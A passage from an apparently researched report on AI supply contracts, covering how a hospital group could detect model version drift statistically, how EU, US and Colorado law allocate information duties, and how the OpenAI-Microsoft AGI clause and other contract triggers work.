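| 92 days (OpenAI's notice for GPT-4o) | 4,600 | 2.9% |
| 180 days (OpenAI's stated minimum) | 9,000 | 2.6% |

With 1,000 summaries a day, a replacement with a serious error rate of 4.6 per cent would make 26 more serious errors a day than GPT-4o, and one at 3.7 per cent would make 17 more. The second 15 days therefore help a good deal, because they make the smaller increase detectable. Extra months add less, and going from 60 days to 180 lowers the detectable rate by only half a percentage point.

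These figures are too optimistic, because the hospitals can't spend the whole window grading. If rewriting the instructions and getting the safety board's approval take ten days, a 30-day window leaves time to grade 1,000 notes, and the smallest detectable rate goes back up to 4.2 per cent.

The hospitals can save work by giving both models the same notes. Only the notes that exactly one model gets wrong show a difference between them. If the replacement also gets wrong half of the notes that GPT-4o does, the hospitals need about 2,350 notes rather than 3,800 to detect a rise in the error rate to 3 per cent. If the two models' errors are unrelated, using the same notes saves almost no work.

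A small test can easily miss a real increase in errors. With 300 notes per version, a true rise from 2 to 3 per cent means about nine errors instead of six, and the test would detect it roughly one time in eight. A finding of "no significant difference" therefore gives a safety board very little reason to approve the replacement. The board could instead require evidence that the new model's error rate is less than one percentage point higher than the old model's. If both models have a 2 per cent error rate, the hospitals need about 2,400 notes per version for an 80 per cent chance of showing this at the usual one-sided 5 per cent level. The parties should agree on which kind of test counts before the test window opens, because with a small sample the first kind favours the developer and the second favours keeping the old model.

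### False alarms

Testing the replacement once is not enough, because version drift can happen at any time. But each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. If the model never changes and the hospitals run a fresh test every month, with a 5 per cent risk each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 per cent. With weekly tests it is 93 per cent. Testing many qualities at once also raises the chance of a false alarm, so a group that tracks 20 separate kinds of error in one test should expect, on average, one to look worse by luck.

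Checking the results before a test is finished also makes a false alarm more likely. If the doctors plan to grade 3,800 notes but check the totals ten times at equal intervals and stop at the first significant result, the risk rises from 5 per cent to about 19 per cent.

A stricter threshold prevents this but requires more notes. To keep the risk at 5 per cent over twelve monthly tests, the hospitals could allow each test a twelfth of that risk. Each test would then need about 6,700 notes per version to catch a rise from 2 to 3 per cent.

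A cheaper option is to treat an alarm as a reason to test again with new notes. Two false alarms in a row occur one time in 400, so the risk over a year of monthly tests is about 3 per cent. But the hospitals would miss more real changes, because two tests that each catch a rise 80 per cent of the time both catch it only 64 per cent of the time. For missing allergies, the hospitals would probably want to limit the model's use after the first alarm and complain to the developer only after the second.

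### Why the buyer needs its own cases

Zava writes that an evaluation window is of little use to a deployer that has no test suite of its own. The developer can't know that the hospitals want allergies at the top, and its benchmarks won't contain their abbreviations or their way of recording a suspected diagnosis. Public tests are also weaker evidence because a developer may have trained its model on the questions.

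The hospitals also need test notes that their engineers never used when rewriting the instructions. Engineers keep adjusting the wording until the model handles the notes they are using correctly, so a good score on those notes is weak evidence of how it will handle new patients' notes.

Testing on harder cases lets a deployer learn more in a short window. Suppose the hospitals pick patients with long drug lists, on whom GPT-4o makes a serious error 10 per cent of the time. They would need only about 680 notes per version, or 45 a day for 15 days, to detect a rise to 15 per cent. This doesn't reveal the error rate on ordinary patients, so the group should also test a random sample. But if the replacement fails badly on the hard notes, the group can reject it early.

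The hospitals should also keep the old model's summaries and the doctors' grades. When a filter changes without a successor model, that archive is the only thing left to compare with. Doctors may grade more strictly as they get used to the system, so someone should mix old and new summaries and have the doctors grade them without knowing which is which. Storing the archive outside the developer's service protects it if that service shuts down. OpenAI scheduled its Evals dashboard and programming interface, a service for running such tests, to shut down on 30 November 2026. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same day, and Zava points out that a team could have had to rebuild its testing tools and test a replacement at the same time.

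### A version record in every response

The simplest way to reveal an unannounced change would be to attach a record to each answer. The record would contain the model's name and a short code for each thing that can change, such as the weights, the safety filter, the default settings and the infrastructure. The developer can compute a code from a file so that almost any edit to the file changes the code, without revealing the file's contents. The hospitals' software would save the record with each summary and raise an alert when a code changed.

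When Fable 5 returned in July 2026, such a record would have shown the same code for the weights and a new one for the filter. For a request that the filter blocked, it would have listed Claude Opus 4.8 as the model that answered. Facchini could not tell why GPT-4.1's judgements of founders had shifted over a year. Such a record would have shown whether the weights had changed or only something around them.

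The record also lets the hospitals test less often, because they know when to test. If the codes change four times a year and the hospitals test only then, the chance of a false alarm over the year is 19 per cent, compared with 93 per cent for weekly tests. They also know which summaries to compare. Without the date of a change, they might pool summaries from before and after it, which would make a difference harder to detect.

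GSA's clause partly addresses this by requiring a summary of the system's recorded steps, including decisions to route a request to one model or another, through a documented programming interface. The requirement covers only steps the system performs and records, so a developer that keeps no record of its filter versions has none to supply. A contractor that lacks a required capability when it wins the contract may develop it later on a best-efforts basis, with an interim substitute. Zava advises buyers to retrieve one such summary during the pilot and check what is missing.

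Developers have reasons to resist a fuller record. An attacker who sees the filter code change knows when to start looking for new weaknesses, though a developer could limit the record to business customers who agree to keep it confidential. A large service may also run two configurations while it introduces a change, so the codes could alternate for days and set off false alarms. The parties could agree to ignore any alternation that lasts less than a week.

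The record is also the developer's own statement, and the hospitals can't inspect the servers to check it. A false code would give them a clearer case against the developer than worse summaries would, but they would first have to discover that the code was false. As a cross-check, they could send the same 100 old notes every night and look for a sudden shift in the answers, such as a drop in length. Models often answer the same request differently, so a small shift could be chance. If the hospitals buy through an integrator, they should ask for the developer's original codes, since the integrator's own version number may stay the same when the underlying model changes.

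## What does the law require each side to tell the other?

A deployer gets a version record or an evaluation window only if its contract provides for one. But some laws require developers and deployers to share information regardless of what their contract says. The broadest is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which sets rules for AI systems according to the risk they pose, and separate rules for general-purpose models such as GPT and Claude.

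In the Act, "provider" can mean either the developer that trains a model or the company that builds a system and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. This second kind of provider, the system provider, is often an integrator, but a hospital group that writes its own summarising software is both a system provider and a deployer.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

EU legislators postponed much of the Act in 2026, partly because the technical standards that companies would use to comply were late. Their amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research briefing revised this October, gives the new dates for the rules on high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as screening job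 applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

| Rule | Who must tell whom | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 53 | Developers must give documentation to companies that build systems on their models | In force since August 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 25 | Suppliers must help the provider of a high-risk system to comply | Not yet applicable |
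| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers must report risks and serious incidents to the system provider | Not yet applicable |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Developers must give deployers technical documentation | Starts on 1 January 2027, with enforcement on hold |

Of the Act's three sets of supply-chain duties, only Article 53 applies so far. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply with it, according to the European Commission's answers to common questions. The hospital group's GPT-4o dates from August 2024 and shuts down in January 2027, so OpenAI will never have to provide Article 53 documentation for it. The grace period does not cover its replacement, gpt-6-luna.

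### The developer's documentation

Article 53(1)(b) requires a developer to write documentation, keep it up to date and make it available to companies that intend to build its model into their systems. The documentation must give these companies "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page. Developers that publish their weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

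The minimum contents listed in Annex XII include the model's intended tasks, its acceptable use policy, its release date, its architecture and number of parameters, the formats and maximum size of its inputs and outputs, its licence, and the type and origin of its training data. The list on the European Commission's *Annex XII* page does not include test results, error rates or a record of changes. A developer that supplied only the listed items might not provide the "good understanding" that Article 53 requires, but it is unclear how much more it must supply.

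The transparency chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) makes the duty more precise. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral have signed. Signatories promise to update the documentation when its contents change, including for new versions of the same model, and to keep the old documents for ten years after the model reaches the market. They also promise to answer a system provider's request for further necessary information within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances.

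Fourteen days can be too long to wait for an answer. Google announced the shutdown of Gemini 3 Pro Preview eleven days ahead, so a customer that asked a question on the day of the announcement might have got its answer three days after the shutdown.

The code includes a form that marks who may see each item. System providers get the model's name, a list of its public versions and the names of any earlier models it was built from. The entry on authenticity can be a secure hash, an identifier like those in a version record. Developers supply it only to regulators, and only on request, although system providers would use it every day.

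The documentation would also have helped little when Fable 5 came back with a new filter, because every entry on the Annex XII list could have stayed the same. A developer might owe an update under the general duty to explain limitations, since a filter that blocks harmless coding requests is a limitation of the service. But the developer could reply that the filter is not part of the model.

### Written agreements and the accidental provider

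For high-risk systems, Article 25(4) requires the system provider and each supplier to set out in writing what information, technical access and other help the supplier will give, so that the system provider can comply with the Act. In March 2026 parliamentary officials agreed to extend the supply-chain duties to developers of general-purpose models, according to *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The amended text now lists AI models among the supplies that need an agreement.

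Article 25 also sets out when a company that only uses a system takes on the provider's duties. This happens if the company puts its own name on a high-risk system, makes a substantial modification to one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. Suppose a European hospital buys a summarising tool from its records-software firm and then uses it to decide who is seen first in the emergency department. The Act lists emergency triage as high-risk, so from December 2027 the hospital would become the provider of a high-risk system and would have to carry out risk management, technical documentation and a conformity assessment.

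The software firm would have to help anyone who turned its tool into a high-risk system. Under the amended wording on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, this help includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The firm can avoid the duty by clearly specifying that nobody may use its tool this way. Developers can presumably do the same in a usage policy, so a deployer that lacks these rights under its contract may not be able to get them by this route.

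Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, points out that the paragraph on written agreements has no such exception. He thinks a supplier should still be able to rule out high-risk uses in its terms, unless it has marketed its product for them or knowingly accepted them. Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, a think tank, and the project was supported by CERRE members Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, though the paper's proposals would burden suppliers as well as protect them.

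A customer that trains a model further on its own data can also become a model provider. According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the Commission's guidelines set the threshold at about a third of the computing power used to train the original model. A hospital group that tunes a model on a few thousand notes uses a tiny fraction of that.

### What deployers must report back

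Article 26 will require deployers of high-risk systems to follow the instructions for use and monitor how the system performs. If they have reason to think that even using the system as instructed creates a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the system provider and the national regulator without undue delay, and stop using the system. After a serious incident, such as a death, they must inform the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the regulator. They must also keep any automatic system logs they control for at least six months.

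These reports may never reach the developer. Suppose a hospital's early-warning tool runs on a language model and misses a patient's decline, and the patient dies. The hospital tells the company that sold it the tool, which has to investigate. But that company reaches the model over the internet and usually can't see the logs on the developer's servers. The Act doesn't separately require suppliers to help, so the company depends on its written agreement with the developer. A second hospital, whose tool comes from another company but runs on the same model, might hear nothing. Schnurr suggests that the industry set up a shared incident database like those in aviation.

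Reporting duties are even less likely to cover ordinary faults. If the share of summaries with serious errors rises from 2 to 3 per cent, that matters a lot to a hospital, but it doesn't legally count as a serious incident until an error hurts someone. The summarising tool is probably not a high-risk system either.

### When does a changed system need a new assessment?

Before a company sells a high-risk system or puts it into use, it must carry out a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements. The Act calls a later change a substantial modification if the assessment did not foresee or plan for it and the change affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The law treats the modified system as new, so it needs another assessment. Under the Commission's general guide to product rules, the company doesn't have to repeat tests on anything the change does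 not affect.

Some changes very likely count as a substantial modification. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) gives the example of a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level jobs, then feeds it staff attendance records, uses it for promotions and adds analysis of video recordings. It is less clear whether the retailer makes a substantial modification if it only lowers the score needed for the shortlist, using a setting the seller provided. It is also unclear whether the seller makes one by replacing the underlying language model with a newer one that changes the software's accuracy. The answer depends largely on which changes the first assessment planned for.

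Under Article 43, changes to a system that goes on learning in use don't count as substantial if the provider fixed them in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation. A provider therefore has a reason to describe its future changes broadly at the start.

Small changes can also add up. An update that lowers a system's detection rate by half a percentage point probably isn't substantial, but ten such updates would take the rate from 85 to 80 per cent. Schnurr proposes that regulators consider a periodic check on whether a series of minor updates amounts to a major one. This seems well worth doing for systems built on models that change several times a year, though he notes that it would add to companies' paperwork.

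The Act fits silent replacements especially badly. Article 25 makes any "third-party" that substantially modifies a high-risk system its new provider. Read literally, this could include a developer that redirects an old model name to a new model and so changes thousands of systems it has never seen. Legislators are very unlikely to have intended this. But if the developer isn't responsible, the system provider is responsible for a change that it didn't make and may not have known about.

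### The American version: a plan approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a more developed form of the same exception for medical devices. Normally a manufacturer needs a new FDA submission before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022 Congress allowed the agency to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device, so that the manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without a new submission. Under the FDA's guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, the plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

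A hypothetical device warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, based on a patient's pulse, temperature and blood tests. The FDA approves it with a plan to retrain it every year on data from new patients. The plan's protocol tests each version on a sealed set of 3,000 patients, 300 of whom had sepsis. The approved version catches 255 of the 300 and raises false alarms for 270 of the other 2,700. The manufacturer may release a retrained version only if it does at least as well on both measures.

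- Inside the plan: the first retrained version catches 264 cases with 243 false alarms. The manufacturer records the results and releases it without a new submission.
- Outside the plan: the manufacturer wants to add a language model that reads the nurses' notes. The plan covers retraining on the same measurements and doesn't mention written notes, so the change needs a new submission, however well the new version scores.

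If a retrained version caught 270 cases but raised 300 false alarms, the manufacturer couldn't release it under the plan. The plan describes that type of change, but the version would fail the protocol.

Suppose the FDA approves the device with the language model, and the manufacturer rents the model from a developer. The plan has to be specific enough for the agency to judge the changes, but the manufacturer can't describe a successor that doesn't exist yet. It could set out tests that any successor must pass, but the FDA might well find that too open-ended. Without such a plan, the device would need a new submission when the developer retires the model. The FDA aims to decide the most common kind of submission within 90 days, not counting time the manufacturer spends answering questions. OpenAI gave 92 days' notice for GPT-4o, which would have left the manufacturer two days to test the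 successor and write the application.

The American plan is stricter than the European exception in one respect, because an FDA reviewer reads it and can refuse it for being too broad. For most uses on the EU's high-risk list, the system provider carries out its own conformity assessment, so no outsider checks how much future change it has allowed itself. Medical devices are different because an independent body usually has to assess them.

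Neither approach deals well with systems that use each other's output. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one company's AI system to score patients' risk before surgery, and another company's system that sets off alarms sooner for high-risk patients. Suppose the alarm system treats a score above 10 as high. The first company recalibrates its system, as its plan allows, and an elderly patient's score falls from 12 to 9. The new score may be more accurate, but the alarms will now go off later for that patient, even though nobody has changed the alarm system. The Act, in Schnurr's words, is "largely silent" on how companies should notify each other of modifications.

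The FDA's powers go a little further. Congress let the agency require that a plan for changing a device include labelling for the device as it changes, and notification if the device doesn't work as intended under the plan. A hospital that uses such a device therefore has a better chance of learning about an update than one that uses a general-purpose model.

### Colorado and other states

Colorado's SB 26-189 requires developers to give deployers technical documentation, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026). It covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people. In May 2026 it replaced the first broad US state law on AI, which Colorado passed in 2024 but which never took effect. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) reports that the new law is narrower and drops the duty on developers and deployers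 to take care to avoid algorithmic discrimination.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the state can't yet enforce it. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over the old law, and LawFuel reports that the court's hold on enforcement also covers the new law until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI doesn't have to make that request until the state finishes its rules, which were still in draft at a hearing on 26 October. The attorney general has said he will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise doesn't bind him and that companies can't base their plans on it.

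Two provisions of Colorado's new AI law would affect contracts about changing models. Developers and deployers can't use a contract to shift responsibility for discrimination claims, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* says that a person who gets an adverse decision can ask for the system's name, version number and developer. A deployer needs the version number to answer, so it has a reason to demand it from its supplier. But a version number doesn't reveal version drift. If a lender had used gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 throughout, an applicant it refused in September 2025 and another it refused a year later would have received the same version number, even though Facchini's tests suggest that the model's judgements had shifted in between.

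Some state rules are already in force. Connecticut's CART Act began to apply on 1 October 2026. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, singles out its requirement that employers disclose in layoff notices whether AI was involved, but this doesn't help a deployer that wants information from a developer. California's privacy regulations probably come closest to what such a deployer needs. Since January 2026, a business that supplies another business with automated decision technology for significant decisions has had to give the buyer the facts it needs for its own risk assessment. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that more of California's rules on such technology start on the same day as Colorado's law. The privacy law covers only commercial businesses of a certain size, so a non-profit hospital cannot rely on it.

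### What secrecy blocks

Both European articles protect trade secrets. A developer can decline to share source code, weights and internal documents, and it has good reasons to be careful with some other information deployers want. If it told every customer about a new way around its safeguards, some would probably leak or use it. Performance figures can also be sensitive because competitors would like to see them.

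Schnurr reads Article 25 as covering only information that the system provider needs for a specific duty under the Act, though he would allow wider requests where the model has more influence on the system's risks. Without this limit, a developer with thousands of customers would spend its time answering speculative questions. On his reading, a company whose high-risk product is mostly a language model could ask for much more than one that uses a model to tidy up the wording of a report.

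He suggests that the developer show the most sensitive facts to a regulator or a trusted third party, which would confirm to customers that the safeguards are adequate. The Act doesn't currently provide for either arrangement. A contract could appoint the third party, and the independent reviewer described earlier could do the job. Sending the information to a regulator instead of the customer would need at least official guidance.

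Secrecy also limits what deployers can report. The most useful evidence that a model has got worse is a set of notes with the faulty summaries beside them, but these are patients' medical records. The hospitals would have to remove names and other identifying details before sharing them, which takes time and can remove the detail that confused the model.

Information also gets lost between companies. The Act requires written agreements between the system provider and its suppliers, but the provider may have no contract with the developer whose model its supplier uses. Schnurr proposes that each company get the information it needs from its own supplier. This is practical because the two already have a contract. However, the Act hardly regulates relationships further up the chain, and a deployer would depend on the least careful company in it.

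### Must a developer announce a change in behaviour?

No general rule in the AI Act requires developers to tell customers when a model changes. In an FAQ answer, the Commission says the evolution of an AI system has no legal implications "in principle", except for high-risk systems. Developers must keep their documentation up to date, but they can update a web page without telling customers it has changed. The code's 14-day promise helps only customers that already have something to ask about. Schnurr argues that suppliers should tell customers about updates without being asked, because customers may not know there is anything to request.

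In the EU, a 2019 directive on digital content and services protects consumers but not businesses. If a trader changes a service in a way that more than slightly harms the consumer's use of it, the trader must give reasonable advance notice, and the consumer can usually leave without charge within 30 days. A doctor who pays for a chatbot subscription for personal use could rely on this, but the hospital that employs the doctor could not.

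The US federal buyers' clause requires sellers to report harmful changes, but only in contracts that include it. Other deployers have to bargain for notice, though from December 2027 Article 25 of the EU AI Act may help some of them argue for it. Providers of high-risk systems must ensure that those systems perform consistently throughout their life. That is hard to do if the underlying model changes without warning, so a provider can argue that notice of changes is part of the "necessary information" that the written agreement must specify. A developer could answer that the provider is free to test the system itself. The Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary model contract terms for these agreements, and including a notice clause would probably help small deployers more than negotiating alone.

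## What event should reopen the agreement?

A deployer that learns of a model change in time to respond can do little about it unless its contract gives it a right to act. The contract can create that right by naming a trigger, which is an event that reopens the terms or shifts rights from one side to the other.

The best-known trigger in the AI industry was the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match or beat people at most mental tasks. For years it was part of the agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft. Microsoft is an investor in OpenAI and also a deployer, since it builds OpenAI's models into its own products, though it is far more powerful than a hospital group. The two companies redefined the trigger, added a panel to check whether it had been met, and then apparently dropped it before OpenAI had declared AGI.

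### Who would declare AGI?

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI (2019) announced that it would cover its computing costs by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies" rather than building a product, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The licence would not cover AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI, according to OpenAI's description of its structure, quoted in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* (Goldman, 2024).

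So OpenAI's board could end Microsoft's access to the most valuable technology either company expected to see. The board was supposed to consult Microsoft first, but Siegler, a technology writer, still calls the arrangement a huge conflict of interest. Microsoft's rights also depended on who sat on the board. Goldman points out that the board in July 2024 was very different from the one before Sam Altman's brief removal as chief executive in November 2023.

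Nobody could have checked the board's answer, because AGI had no agreed meaning. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The 2019 announcement described a system that masters more fields than any one human. A model could meet that description and still be unable to lay bricks or turn a patient in bed, which are also economically valuable work. In 2024 OpenAI showed its staff a five-level scale of AI progress, from chatbots to AI that can do the work of a whole organisation, but didn't mark any level as AGI. METR, which evaluates AI models, has noted that definitions outside the company vary too.

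OpenAI and Microsoft's 2023 agreement reportedly defined AGI by profit. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total, according to a report by The Information that Willison (2026) repeats in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. Microsoft targeted a $92 billion return in its planning documents from early 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). If the two figures measure the same thing, most of the $100 billion was owed to Microsoft.

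Profits are easier for an accountant to check than intelligence, but this definition depended on the ability to generate profits, so somebody would have had to forecast them. OpenAI also decides how much of its revenue to spend on data centres, so it can keep its profits low for years.

The bigger fault was that profit has little to do with danger. A very profitable advertising tool might have counted as AGI, while an AI that could design a pathogen but earned nothing would not have. Microsoft could lose its licence only once OpenAI was able to pay its investors everything it owed them, which protected Microsoft well but hardly protected the public.

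### From a panel to fixed dates

In 2025 OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated mission as well as profit. On 11 September the two signed a non-binding memorandum and were still working on the contract, according to Microsoft (2025). They announced the final agreement on 28 October.

Under the new terms, OpenAI would still declare when it had reached AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration (OpenAI, 2025). Reaching AGI would also change less than before. Microsoft kept its rights to models and products through 2032, including models made after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Verified AGI would still have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights and the companies' revenue sharing. It would also have ended Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research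 methods, but that access was due to end after 2030 anyway.

Microsoft had reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI early because of one impressive model (Nolan, 2025, *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*). A panel that reviews such declarations can deter this even if its members can't define AGI precisely. Suppose a successful declaration would save OpenAI $20 billion, and a failed one would cost it $3 billion in lawsuits and lost goodwill. If a doubtful declaration had an even chance of standing, OpenAI would gain $8.5 billion on average by making it. If a panel cut that chance to one in ten, OpenAI would lose $0.7 billion on average, so it would do better to wait.

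But the panel could only rule on a declaration that OpenAI had already made, and nothing in the announcement let Microsoft or the panel start the process. The companies had not disclosed who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use or what AGI meant, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*. Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" a few months earlier. He and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, aimed to develop a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and planned to define what that meant when they got there, The Decoder reported.

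On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, Microsoft's rival in cloud computing. The same day, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for determining whether AGI had been reached were unchanged, and that Microsoft's licence was still exclusive (OpenAI, 2026).

That lasted two months. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced that its revenue-share payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a total cap. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products still runs through 2032, but OpenAI can now license them to others and sell all its products on any cloud. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a revenue share.

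Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead, as does Foley (2026) in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, and they are probably right. But the companies published only a summary of the contract, and it does not mention the research methods. Under the October terms, Microsoft would have lost its rights to those methods once the panel verified AGI, so the panel could conceivably still be needed for that one purpose.

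The companies do not appear to have changed the terms again since April. On 28 July, Malik (2026) reported in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* that they had revised the partnership, but every new term he lists was in the April announcement. Ten days later, the Chinese business outlet Yicai published a longer account by 陆 (2026), *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温*, and the latest amendment in it is also from April.

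OpenAI's restructuring reopened its agreement with Microsoft in 2025. In 2026 the cause was probably OpenAI's dealings with other cloud companies, since Foley thinks that in the April terms Microsoft approved what OpenAI was already doing with AWS and Google. Neither event was a trigger in the published terms, and AGI never reopened the agreement. Microsoft didn't need a trigger, because OpenAI wanted things that only Microsoft could grant. OpenAI needs nothing from the hospital group, so their agreement reopens only if the contract provides for that.

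### Testing a trigger

The AGI clause failed in ways that suggest four tests. Both sides should be able to see that the event has happened. A third party, such as an arbitrator, should be able to verify it. Neither side should be able to bring it about or delay it at will. And the consequence should be in proportion to the event. Here is how five possible triggers would do in the hospital group's contract:

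| Trigger | Both sides can see it | A third party can verify it | Neither side controls it | The consequence can be proportionate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer declares a new capability | Only the declaration | Only with an agreed definition | No | Poorly, because the answer is yes or no |
| A model misses a benchmark threshold | Yes, if both get the results | Yes | Mostly, if the questions are secret and the test dates fixed | Yes, payments can rise with the error rate |
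| A serious incident | Only after one side reports it | The harm, but often not the cause | Mostly, though either side can delay a report | Yes, if it covers only the affected use |
| The developer retires the model | Yes | Yes | No, the developer picks the date | Yes, payments can rise with the missing notice |
| A fixed date | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only for mild consequences, such as a review |

A party's control over a trigger matters most when that party gains from setting it off. Declaring AGI, for example, would have freed OpenAI from obligations to Microsoft. A developer also decides when to retire a model, but if it must pay for giving short notice, it has no reason to retire the model early just to set off the trigger. Retirement is therefore a good trigger despite the "No" in its row, and it is the easiest of the five to prove.

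The hospitals, as well as the developer, could skew a benchmark, because the hospitals' own doctors could grade harshly when the group wants a discount. The independent reviewer described earlier could hold the questions and do the grading. The threshold must also be based on something the deployer cares about. In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to limit the computing power of any models that Microsoft built towards AGI with OpenAI's technology. An auditor could check computing power from records, but a hospital couldn't use it to judge how well a model handles allergies.

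Incidents are harder to use as a trigger, because the consequence of a report affects what hospitals report. The hospitals have a reason to blame the model for a tired doctor's errors if a serious incident obliges the developer to pay, and a reason to call the same errors minor if it switches off a tool they depend on. The first consequence should therefore be a joint investigation and a limit on the affected use, with payment decided only after someone has established the cause. A regulator's decision that a changed system needs a new assessment would be easier to prove, but it could come long after the change.

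No one can manipulate a date, which is probably why Microsoft and OpenAI ended up with 2030 and 2032. But a review every six months could have missed the eight-week life of gemini-3.7-flash entirely, though it might still catch drift too slow to cross a threshold in any one month. For the hospitals, the best combination is probably to reopen the agreement when a model is retired or a benchmark threshold is crossed, with a review every six months as a backup.

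A trigger with one big consequence also makes the two sides fight over borderline cases. Suppose the developer owes the hospitals $30,000 if its replacement model makes serious errors in at least 45 of 1,500 test notes, or 3 per cent. At 44 it owes nothing, so the whole sum can depend on how one doctor grades one note. Suppose instead that it owes $2,000 for every such note above 30, the number that the old model's 2 per cent error rate would produce. It would still owe $30,000 at 45, but regrading one note would change the payment by only $2,000.

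The AGI clause had the same fault with far more money at stake. 陆 reports that Microsoft earned $24.1 billion from its commercial agreements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including its revenue share. Under the October terms, the revenue share would have ended if the panel had answered yes to a single question, one that Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, answered differently.

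### What should follow

Many contracts that provide for an unexpected event require only that the two sides talk. If no interim terms apply until they agree, the talks favour whichever side loses less by waiting.

Suppose a new safety filter blocks some of the hospitals' summaries, and doctors spend $4,000 worth of time a week writing them by hand. The developer could adjust the filter for this customer for $20,000. If the contract requires only talks, the filter stays as it is during the talks. The hospitals lose $4,000 a week, while the developer loses nothing and puts off spending the $20,000. After ten weeks, the hospitals have lost $40,000. If the developer offers them a partial fix in the second week, they will probably take it.

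An interim term could require the developer to credit the hospitals $2,000 a week until the two sides settle. Each side would then lose $2,000 a week. After ten weeks the developer would have paid as much as the adjustment costs, so it has a good reason to make the adjustment at once. The credit mustn't be too generous. At $5,000 a week, the hospitals would gain $1,000 from each week of talks and would have a reason to stall.

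Something similar may have happened to OpenAI. Its talks with Microsoft took nearly a year, and Nolan calls them the main obstacle to the restructuring. SoftBank and other investors had made part of their funding conditional on the restructuring, while Microsoft kept its existing rights during the talks, so each month of delay probably hurt OpenAI more than Microsoft. Microsoft gave up its exclusive position as OpenAI's cloud supplier, but the technology analyst Zeus Kerravala told Nolan that the concessions it won in return outweighed this. Delay can't fully explain the outcome, though, because OpenAI had a threat of its own for as long as it alone could declare AGI.

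For the hospital group, the steps after a trigger could be:

1. Talks start within five working days and last at most 30 days. If the two sides have a joint committee, it can hold them.
2. Interim terms apply from the day of the trigger. The old version stays available at the old price if the developer is still running it. If not, the hospitals get the weekly credit.
3. Either side may suspend the use that the trigger concerns, such as summaries for intensive care, if it gives a written safety reason. The suspension ends when the model passes an agreed test.
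4. If the talks fail, the hospitals may leave without paying the rest of their minimum spend, and the developer returns their data.

OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that it would shut down the hospitals' GPT-4o. Under these terms, talks would have started by 21 October and ended by 20 November. If the talks had failed, the hospitals would have had nearly eight weeks to move to another developer before the shutdown.

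OpenAI might not care much about losing a customer of this size, so the hospitals' main leverage is the credit, which costs OpenAI money as long as it delays.

Suspension should stay separate from the bargaining. If either side could suspend the service whenever talks went badly, the developer could restore the pressure that the interim terms had removed. The third step therefore requires a safety reason and a test that ends the suspension.

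### People outside the agreement

OpenAI and Microsoft originally included the AGI clause to keep a potentially powerful technology out of commercial use, according to a Financial Times report that The Decoder summarised. If so, the clause was mainly meant to benefit people outside the agreement, who had no say when the two companies dropped it.

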